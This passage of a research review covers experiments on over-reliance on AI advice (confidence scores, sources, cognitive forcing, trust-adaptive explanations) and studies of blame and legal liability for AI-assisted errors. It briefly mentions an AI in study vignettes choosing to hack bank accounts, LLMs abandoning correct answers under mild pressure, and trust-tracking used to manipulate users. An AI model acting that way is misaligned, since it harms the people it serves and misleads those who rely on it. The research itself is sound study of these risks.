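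## Experiments on designs meant to calibrate trust

Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues skipped checking because it would have taken up the time they hoped to save by using AI. This is reasonable if errors are rare or harmless. It also suggests that a design could reduce over-reliance by making checks quicker or showing users which answers to check. Researchers have tested both ideas, along with designs that slow users down, adapt to how much users trust the system, or let users and the system discuss their disagreements.

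### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) uses a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics to explain when people check an AI's advice. A user can accept the advice without examining it, do the task herself, or verify the advice, perhaps with the help of an explanation. She weighs the benefit of engaging with the task against the effort it takes, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes verification easy enough to be worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no reduction because their explanations did not make engaging with the task any easier.

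Suppose, with invented figures, that the production manager expects the assistant to be right 90% of the time, and that she loses 60 minutes of production if she acts on a wrong answer. If she accepts answers unchecked, she loses an average of 6 minutes per answer (10% of 60). Finding the cause herself would take 30 minutes and checking the answer against the stoppage log would take 15, so she does neither. If the assistant links each claim to the relevant lines of the log, a check might take 3 minutes, which makes it worth doing. A longer written justification would give her more to read, but the check would still take 15 minutes.

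The same reasoning predicts that people will check less as assistants improve. If the manager expects the assistant to be right 98% of the time, she expects to lose only 1.2 minutes on average by accepting an answer unchecked, so even the 3-minute check takes longer than it saves. She would then accept every wrong answer, although there would be far fewer of them. The reasoning also predicts that people will check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them, which is one argument for making users answerable for their decisions.

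In the example, the manager knows how often the assistant is wrong. In practice she has to guess, and she can't tell from an average error rate which answers to doubt.

### Confidence scores and hedged wording

A confidence score can supply that information. Suppose the manager alone is right 70% of the time on every type of question. The assistant is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other, so its average is also 70%. If it reports these figures accurately, she can follow it on the first half and use her own judgement on the rest, and she will be right 80% of the time. If it reports 90% for every answer, she has no reason not to follow it every time, and she will be right 70% of the time.

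Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores on 184 people who solved logic puzzles with AI advice. Calibrated scores improved accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%), while miscalibrated scores improved it by 2% (0% to 4%). Calibrated scores helped because participants relied on them, but this reliance also led to two kinds of error. High confidence led participants to accept wrong recommendations, and when the scores were miscalibrated, low confidence led them to reject correct ones, which Fregosi and colleagues call conservatism bias.

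Participants found the system more useful when its confidence was well calibrated, but also when its confidence was high. A company that chose an assistant by user ratings could therefore end up with one that merely sounds certain.

A good confidence score is harder to provide in a conversation. Tests without users have found that persuasive feedback can make a model's confidence less accurate, so a score calibrated for the first answer may mislead by the third. The puzzles involved no such feedback, and the warning lights that helped physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also came with prepared text.

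An assistant can also express doubt in words or highlight the uncertain parts of its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments on both methods, in which some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on LLMs appropriately and others did not. Hedged wording, like a score, helps only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. In the conversation logs, users checked hedged answers only slightly more often than others.

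### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment on what should accompany an answer. They gave 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one prepared answer attributed to a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of these answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

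| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would ask a follow-up question (Theta right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71% / 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28% / 28% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34% / 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 13% / 26% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The result for sources fits the account that reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, since a link lets the user quickly check the answer against something the model did not write.

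Surprisingly, people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. They also did not ask for participants' own answers first, so some of the agreement may have had nothing to do with Theta.

The last column matters most for conversation. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants said they would ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28% said so after an explanation. An assistant that explains itself fully in its first reply may therefore remove the user's reason to question it. The experiment allowed no second turn, so these figures measure only intentions, and the questions that participants chose not to ask may have been useless.

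Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source agreed with it 63% of the time and gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% right answers among those who left the sources closed. Part of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

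The sources were also real pages, relevant to the question and mostly accurate, which may be better than what a user would get from an actual assistant. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might increase over-reliance.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when Theta's explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained these unplanned contradictions. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. But with contradictions in only three questions, the difference in agreement may be due to other features of those questions. Kim and colleagues suggest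 software that detects contradictions and highlights them for the user, but they did not build or test it.

### A map of what the chatbot retrieved

A workplace chatbot can retrieve the wrong documents before it writes an answer. The production manager's assistant might retrieve the maintenance emails for machine 7 but not the night shift's log. A source link next to a sentence would not reveal the missing log, because it shows only what the assistant used.

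*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that displays the whole collection of emails, files, messages and calendar events next to the chat. It draws each item as a dot in a rectangle divided into topics, with larger areas for topics that contain more items. After each question, it highlights the items the chatbot retrieved. The user can open individual files or drag a group of items into the chat to restrict the next answer to them.

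Fourteen people who had used Microsoft's workplace chatbot tried a plain chat and then VizCopilot on the invented records of a company with about 1,000 employees. With the plain chat, some tested answers by repeating or rewording the question, which took a lot of time and generally didn't work. VizCopilot's map let them see at a glance whether the chatbot had missed a relevant topic. Most used drag-and-drop to correct what the chatbot was reading, and they reported noticeably better answers.

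The map also helped participants catch a harder error. When they asked who a certain employee was, the chatbot merged different people with the same name into one. The retrieved files seemed right at first, but 10 of the 14 participants noticed the mistake when they looked at the files themselves.

This is one of the few designs that people have tried in a real exchange of several turns, but the evidence is qualitative. Everyone used the plain chat first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Lee and colleagues also did not count how many wrong answers participants accepted with each interface. Participants said seeing the retrieved data increased their trust, but that trust could be misplaced, because the map shows what the model received and not how it combined the material.

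The display did not solve the problem of motivation either. People were less likely to check when a question felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple. Some distrusted the AI-written summaries meant to save them from reading files. Lee and colleagues concede that the interface can overwhelm people at first. Stating next to each chart whether it shows means or totals, an idea from the novices' chart sessions, would demand less of the user, but nobody has tested it.

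### Making people think before they accept

Sources and maps let users decide whether to check the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing takes away some of that choice, for instance by making users give their own answer first or wait before they can accept the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared such designs with ordinary explanations of the AI's recommendations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance.

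It had two drawbacks. People tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more than those who dislike it, though the latter may be the ones who most need protection.

An assistant can also make people think by asking them a question instead of giving them a reason. The production manager's assistant told her that the stoppages began two days before the new material arrived. It could have asked, "If the stoppages began before the batch arrived, could the batch have caused them?" She would have the same fact but would have to draw the conclusion herself.

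*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations framed as questions made people better at judging logic than explanations that stated causes. That skill would help the manager spot the assistant's bad inferences, but not notice that the log omits some stoppages, because reasoning from an incomplete log can be valid.

### Adapting to the user's trust

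If explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, they might help those who accept too little of it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a system that gives arguments for its advice when the user's trust is low and arguments against it when trust is high.

Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. Everyone worked through 30 separate problems in the same steps:

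1. The participant gave an answer.
2. She saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change her own.
3. She learned the correct answer.
4. She rated her trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The system used the trust rating from the previous problem, so it did not have to estimate trust. It treated ratings of 4 or less as low and ratings above 8 as high. Both extremes were associated with errors. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

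In the paper's abstract, the headline gains are "up to 38%" less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy. These come from different designs and different moments:

| Design and when it applied | Reduction in the error it targeted | Reduction in over- and under-reliance combined | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation, low trust | Under-reliance: 13–31% | 9–**38%** | 10–19% |
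| Counter-explanation, high trust | Over-reliance: 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–**20%** |

The ranges cover doctors, laypeople with a calibrated AI, and laypeople with an overconfident AI. All the figures count only problems on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, so a large gain on these problems can be small overall. For example, if a user disagreed with the AI on 40% of problems and her trust was high in a third of those, a gain of 20 percentage points on that third would raise her total accuracy by about 2.7 points (0.4 × ⅓ × 20).

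Timing seems to matter as well as content. When the AI gave supporting explanations for every problem, the doctors' accuracy fell. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than occasional ones, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A compulsory 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance among laypeople, although it gave them no new information. At moments of low trust, displaying the message "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds, while the system did no extra reasoning, did not help.

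Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the main one with a small LLM (LLaMA-3.1-8B) and 30 laypeople in each group. With the adaptive version, over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

One weakness is that the researchers compared the groups' low-trust moments. They assigned people to groups at random, but people's later trust depended on what the system had shown them. If supporting explanations win over mildly doubtful users, only the most sceptical will remain in that group's low-trust moments, and the comparison will no longer be between similar people. This could make the explanations look better or worse than they are.

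A bigger obstacle in practice is that most assistants have no measure of how much the user trusts them. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. No method scored above 0.5 for either low or high trust on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas the production manager learns it only if someone inspects the machine.

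The design could also do harm when the user's doubt is justified, because an assistant that argues harder for its answer whenever the user hesitates will sometimes argue for a wrong one. Srinivasan and Thomason say that designers should tell users when a system is tracking their trust, and that nobody should use such tracking to manipulate people.

### Discussing points of disagreement

In all of Srinivasan and Thomason's tests, the user could only accept or reject the AI's answer as a whole, even if she agreed with most of its reasons and objected to only one. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that breaks the decision into its relevant factors. The person and the AI each give an opinion on every factor, discuss the ones they disagree on, and update their decisions. For the production manager, these factors could be the number of stoppages,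 the age of the bearing and the cost of a late order.

In the discussion, a model built for the particular decision supplies the assessment, and an LLM presents it in conversation and interprets the user's replies. Because the assessment does not come from the LLM, this design could limit the problem of LLMs abandoning a correct answer under mild pressure, though the LLM could still misreport the assessment.

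In an exploratory evaluation involving graduate admissions decisions, people who used the deliberative assistant relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than those who used a conventional assistant that explained its advice. The cause may have been the conversation or the requirement to form an opinion on each factor, which is itself a kind of cognitive forcing. In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, however, the assistant moved many people towards a ranking chosen in advance. Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them, so the admissions result may not apply to an assistant that only argues its own side.

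### Six interfaces for the same decision

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six additions to AI advice in one experiment. Their 108 participants each made 20 choices between two meals for a person with type 2 diabetes. They chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's pick, and chose a third time after seeing one of the following, with 18 people in each group:

- a written explanation
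- a picture with the foods labelled
- the AI's confidence, next to an estimate of how likely the participant was to be right
- a request to rate both the AI's confidence and their own
- questions from the AI about the meals
- a chart of how often the AI and the participant had been right so far

The advice itself raised participants' accuracy only from 64.6% to 67.5%, although the AI was right in 77.5% of cases. These percentages come from the paper's counts of changed answers, as do Schemmer's two measures: participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice in 42% of cases, and those who were right at first resisted wrong advice in 54%.

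Of the six additions, confidence has the best evidence. It significantly increased accuracy (*p* = 0.004) and helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. Written explanations also seem to have increased accuracy (*p* = 0.018), but one passage in the paper attributes this result to the labelled pictures. Only the result for confidence would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The abstract lists the performance chart among the significant improvements, although the chart's *p* value was 0.092.

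Chen and colleagues report contradictory results for the AI's questions. They say in one place that the questions significantly improved people's reliance, and in another that the questions made it worse. In the text, they also attribute a significant fall in trust to the questions, but the results table lists that fall under the performance chart.

The findings on burden are no more reliable. Chen and colleagues conclude that written explanations made the system more complex to use, because ratings of "complexity" rose. But the scale ran from 1 for "very complex" to 7 for "very simple", so a higher rating meant people found the system simpler. The ratings before the experiment also concerned other AI tools that participants had used, so the change between the earlier and later ratings does not isolate the effect of the interface.

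Finally, no group chose a third time without seeing anything new. A second look at the meals might account for part of any improvement.

### Weighing over-reliance against under-reliance

The net effect of a design that makes people more sceptical depends on how often the assistant is right, as with the physicians' warning lights. If a share *p* of its answers is right, and the design reduces acceptance of wrong answers by *x* percentage points and of right answers by *y*, accuracy in a yes-or-no decision changes by (1 − *p*)*x* − *py* points.

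In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, showing sources alone rather than with an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 6.5. Sources alone therefore lead to more accurate decisions only if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, removing the explanation would lower the accuracy of their decisions by about 5 points.

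This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much damage as rejecting a right one, sources alone would be the better choice even at 90%. The production manager might compare the harm of running a machine until it breaks with the harm of stopping it for an unnecessary inspection.

The combined score used by Srinivasan and Thomason also involves a choice of this kind, because it adds the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, which weights them as if the AI were wrong half the time. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a percentage point of under-reliance causes nine times as many mistakes as a percentage point of over-reliance, so a design could improve the combined score and still lower accuracy.

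In the table below, "multi-turn" means people tried the design in a conversation, and "single answers" means they responded to separate pieces of advice. The figures for explanations and sources are differences from an answer with neither.

| Design | Who tried it | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Burden on the user | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence scores | 184 people, logic puzzles | Lower than with miscalibrated scores | Lower than with miscalibrated scores | One number to read | Single answers |
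| LLM explanations | 308 US adults, factual questions | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points | Up to 10 seconds per question | Single answers |
| Links to accurate sources | The same 308 adults | Down 10.0 points | Down 6.2 points | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Single answers |
| Map of retrieved documents | 14 users of a workplace chatbot | No rate; 10 of 14 noticed one error | No rate | Hard to learn at first | Multi-turn |
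| Cognitive forcing | People with high and low need for cognition | Lower than with explanations | Unclear | More effort; people like it less | Single answers |
| Explanations framed as questions | People judging logic | Unclear; logical judgement improved | Unclear | User draws the conclusion | Single answers |
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Laypeople and doctors | Any rise smaller than the fall in under-reliance | Down 13–31% | 15-second wait; regular trust ratings | Single answers |
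| Counter-explanation at high trust | Laypeople and doctors | Down 10–23% | Any rise smaller than the fall in over-reliance | An objection to read; regular trust ratings | Single answers |
| Pause at high trust | Laypeople | Lower | Any rise smaller than the fall in over-reliance | 10 seconds; regular trust ratings | Single answers |
| Discussion of each factor | People judging graduate admissions | Reliance more appropriate overall | Reliance more appropriate overall | An opinion on every factor, then a discussion | Multi-turn |
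| AI's confidence next to the user's | 18 people, meal choices | Reported lower | Reported lower | Two numbers to compare | Single answers |
| AI's questions about the options | 18 people, meal choices | Contradictory | Contradictory | Several questions per decision | Single answers |
| Mean or total stated next to a chart | Nobody yet | Unknown | Unknown | A short label to read | Proposed only |
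| Automatic highlighting of contradictions | Nobody yet | Unknown | Unknown | Highlighted text to compare | Proposed only |
| Adaptation to trust inferred from a conversation | Nobody yet | Unknown | Unknown | No trust ratings needed | Proposed only |

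## Experiments on who is held responsible

Even a good design will let some errors through. If the inspection finds nothing wrong with machine 7, the plant director will want someone to answer for the idle half-day. This raises three separate questions: whom other people blame, how responsible the manager feels, and whether she would have checked the assistant's answers more carefully if she had expected to justify her decision.

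### Punishment after advice from a person or an AI

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured blame by how much people would pay to punish a decision-maker. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and giving 40 of them to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what a decision-maker had chosen, what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

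| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent, human adviser | Points spent, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the selfish option | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Recommended the generous option | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without any advice, the average punishment was 5.41. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a person or an AI had given it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sources of selfish advice runs from −0.34 to 0.30 points, so any real difference is probably small.

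The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the decision-maker) to 100 (all with the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. For generous advice, the averages were 37.5 and 35.0. These differences of 2.0 and 2.6 points are statistically significant but tiny. Their partial eta squared values are 0.002 and 0.004, so the type of adviser explained less than half a percent of the variation not due to other factors. Whether the decision-maker had followed the advice mattered about ten times as much. When someone acted selfishly against a human adviser's recommendation, the average was 15.9.

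The evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, and they did not read the advice. Someone who makes a selfish choice also does so deliberately, whereas a manager who acts on a wrong answer has made a mistake in good faith.

### Blame when the AI chooses the means

For Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, the AI did more than advise. British and American participants read about an AI system that took money by hacking bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. Three groups of just over 50 people read different versions:

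| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| User asked for money, AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. Ratings of who caused the loss followed the same pattern (82 for the user and 62 for the AI in the first version, 51 and 80 in the second, and 48 and 78 in the third).

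Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blame an AI more when it has more autonomy. But the user orders a crime in the first version and only asks for money in the second, so her intentions change along with the AI's autonomy. The AI has much more autonomy in the third version than in the second, yet the ratings barely change. The user's intentions therefore explain the results at least as well as the AI's autonomy does.

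In another experiment, the person and the AI swapped roles. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did so, participants gave the person 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person thought of hacking, the person received 94 points and the AI 26. These scenarios are closer to the production manager's situation because a human carries out the act. Her assistant never recommended stopping the machine, just as the AI in the second scenario did not propose hacking. This suggests that most of the blame would fall on her, although hacking a bank is very different from ordering an unnecessary inspection.

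Blame also depends on who appears in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped or ignored security tests, participants considered the developer a major cause. Ratings of the AI stayed about the same, but ratings of the user fell, especially when she had not asked for the hacking.

### Doctors who follow or override AI

Mock-juror studies, in which people judge an invented lawsuit, give a better idea of how people judge honest mistakes. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a vendor of AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if an AI had flagged it, and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

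Jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when they were told the AI's error rates. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overriding its alarm about the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This is reasonable, because an alarm that is wrong half the time gives a radiologist less reason to doubt their own reading. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong lowered the share from a half to a third.

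Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result can also affect how jurors judge an error. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by members of the same team, with 282 people acting as jurors. In the scenario, an AI correctly flagged a scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* explains that the patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand without AI.

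Reading the scan first without AI is a form of cognitive forcing. The extra reading did not prevent the error, so the jurors were giving credit for the procedure. They may have valued the independent judgement or just the extra effort, since the careful radiologist differed from the other in both.

These radiologists had all either rejected a correct AI warning or made the same mistake as the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a scenario, first suggested by Price and colleagues, in which both accepting and rejecting the AI's advice could lead to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American laypeople and extended it to 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views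 matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. In the scenario, a doctor gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
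|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | about 6.06 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The paper misprints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, but the confidence interval for a related comparison implies about 6.06.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally, but the AI's advice still affected the ratings. A doctor who rejects unusual advice both disagrees with the AI and gives the standard dose, and comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these two effects. Among the Americans, agreement from the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed. When the advice is unusual, the two effects nearly cancel, so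 accepting it was rated 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, a difference of 0.13 points.

Averaged over both doses, the AI's agreement improved ratings by 0.50 points among the German physicians and 0.19 among the German laypeople. These effects are modest on a seven-point scale, and every average is above the midpoint, but they are in the same direction as those in the studies of radiologists. A doctor who expects a lawsuit is safer agreeing with the AI, even if she has good reasons to doubt it.

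### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

An AI system cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a court, so any blame that people assign to it has to be reassigned. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign it by asking 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a business's data. At first, the jurors could blame the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not legally bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

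About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. Blame was only weakly related to seeing AI as human-like. It correlated at 0.12 with the belief that AI systems can plan and control themselves and at 0.11 with the belief that they can feel, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

Three jurors started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript but reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

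| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the whole share to the company. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C gave all of it, plus some of the company's original share, to the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame to the victim or the user "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of 97 judgements (73%) under the standard that the company should take over the whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) under the standard that accepts proportional scaling.

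The lower figure is the better evidence that people actively shift blame towards individuals, because Juror B's answer only preserves his earlier view of the three parties. Even that figure may be too high, since no group answered twice with the AI still on the list and some people may simply have changed their minds.

### How responsible users feel

Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that people who consult an LLM misjudge their control and responsibility. A user believes she is fully in control because she can rewrite a question, ask for another answer or ignore the reply, but the replies influence how she sees the problem and which options seem important. She also believes that the responsibility is entirely hers, but if the decision goes badly, she can shift part of it to the system or its designers. She can then say both that she only used a tool and that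 the decision was her own.

The essay is conceptual, and Bertina and Shakeri distinguish their hypotheses from the evidence they cite. The claim about influence has good support, for instance from the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues. But participants in that experiment noticed the AI's influence, so at least afterwards they did not believe they had decided entirely by themselves.

The claim about shared blame also has some support. Bertina and Shakeri cite a review by Baines and colleagues, which found that after bad outcomes, people distribute blame among themselves, the system and its designers. This may not be specific to AI, since Leib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people felt the same degree of shared responsibility whether a person or an AI had advised them. It is also not clearly an illusion, because the uninvolved evaluators in the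 punishment experiment gave an AI adviser about a third of the responsibility when someone followed its advice.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that people choose AI advisers to share blame. Bertina and Shakeri draw this idea from work by Gazit and colleagues, but people in that work considered human advisers more responsible than algorithms, which suggests that someone who wants to share blame should prefer a human. Leib and colleagues cite a study by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers with this motive did prefer human advisers.

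Delegating a task may have a stronger effect than asking for advice. Leib and colleagues describe experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were more dishonest for profit when they delegated the decision to an AI. They were also more dishonest when they could give the AI a general goal than when they had to write explicit rules. A vague goal lets a person benefit from a lie without asking for one, which would fit a weaker sense of responsibility. But dishonesty doesn't measure how responsible people feel, and the production manager has nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

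Professionals often expect to be blamed themselves. In the interview study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist discussed a doctor who trusted a machine's assessment before a patient's suicide, and said it was "still the psychiatrist's fault". Other physicians were unsure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable. These answers are about how others will respond to a failure, and people can expect to be blamed without feeling that they deserve it.

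### Answering for a decision as a reason to check

If people check too little because mistakes have no consequences for them, making them answer for their decisions should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a simulated flight task and an automated aid that sometimes failed. They studied errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid despite better information from elsewhere.

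Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Skitka and colleagues attributed errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to people not taking other information into account and believing that the aid had better judgement. Accountability can plausibly reduce both kinds of error by keeping people alert and making them look for reasons they could defend.

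In the flight task, participants could check the aid against instruments. The production manager often has only the assistant's replies, and if she can't see the original log, being held accountable won't help her notice a missing night shift. It might make matters worse if it led her to ask the assistant for a more convincing justification. None of the experiments on conversation described so far varied whether participants had to justify their decisions. A new experiment could tell a random half of the users that they will have to justify theirs, then plant errors in some of an LLM's replies. It should also count how often users reject correct replies, because fear of blame may make them too cautious.

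What people are held accountable for also matters. Skitka's participants were accountable for their performance or accuracy, but the mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI caught than for missing one that the AI also missed. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the double-reading study, says this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. If so, accountability could lead people to agree with AI without checking its answers.

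In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 responding radiologists (32%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the tool. Only four (6%) agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had marked it negative, though this is self-reported.

### A responsibility gap or a moral crumple zone

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody is properly responsible for it. As Bertina and Shakeri summarise his argument, a learning system's behaviour can be too unpredictable and opaque for anyone to hold its designers or operators fully responsible for a particular outcome.

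In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Both accounts imply that blaming the manager may be unfair, but they differ on whether someone else deserves the blame. For example, the assistant might have left the night shift out of its calculation. If ordinary testing by the supplier or the company would have revealed this fault, one of them is responsible, and blaming only the manager fits Elish's account. If no reasonable test could have found it and nobody was careless in deploying the assistant, the case is closer to Matthias's gap. Deciding which account applies requires facts about the fault, the tests and the manager's access to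 the data. Jurors' opinions cannot decide it, because people can blame someone who does not deserve it.

Experiments can show whether people blame whoever had control, and the results so far are mixed. Users in Carro and Lagnado's study received 49 points of blame even when the AI had chosen both the goal and the crime, which looks like a crumple zone. The leakage of blame to users and victims also looks like one. But jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had read a scan twice or had used an AI with many false alarms, so they considered how reasonable the decision was. Users also received less blame when the story included a developer, which suggests that a crumple zone depends partly on people not seeing the company's role.

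A more direct test would keep the manager's wrong decision the same and vary only whether she could have noticed the error, for instance by stating the calculation next to the chart or hiding it. If observers blamed her equally in both cases, that would support the crumple zone explanation. If they blamed her less and the company more when the calculation was hidden, they would be assigning blame according to control. If they blamed her less and nobody else more, they would be perceiving a responsibility gap. The test would need a separate scale for each party, as in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, because jurors who must divide 100% of the fault, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, cannot answer that nobody is responsible.

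### Blame for a decision made over several turns

Most of these scenarios contain one clear recommendation, which the person accepts or rejects. In the punishment experiment, whether the person accepted the recommendation changed responsibility ratings by about 20 points, far more than whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The production manager's case is harder to classify because her assistant attributed the problem to machine 7 but never recommended stopping it. Observers might disagree about whether she followed its advice or decided alone.

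Her follow-up questions could also affect how others judge her. The radiologist's second reading reduced blame although it did not prevent the error, and the two questions in her conversation log might do the same, even though neither tested the assistant's method. But the log could equally count against her, because someone who already knows where the error lies can easily see which question she should have asked. To find out, researchers would have to show observers the whole conversation and vary whether the questions could have exposed the error.

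## Court cases, official rules and organisational failures

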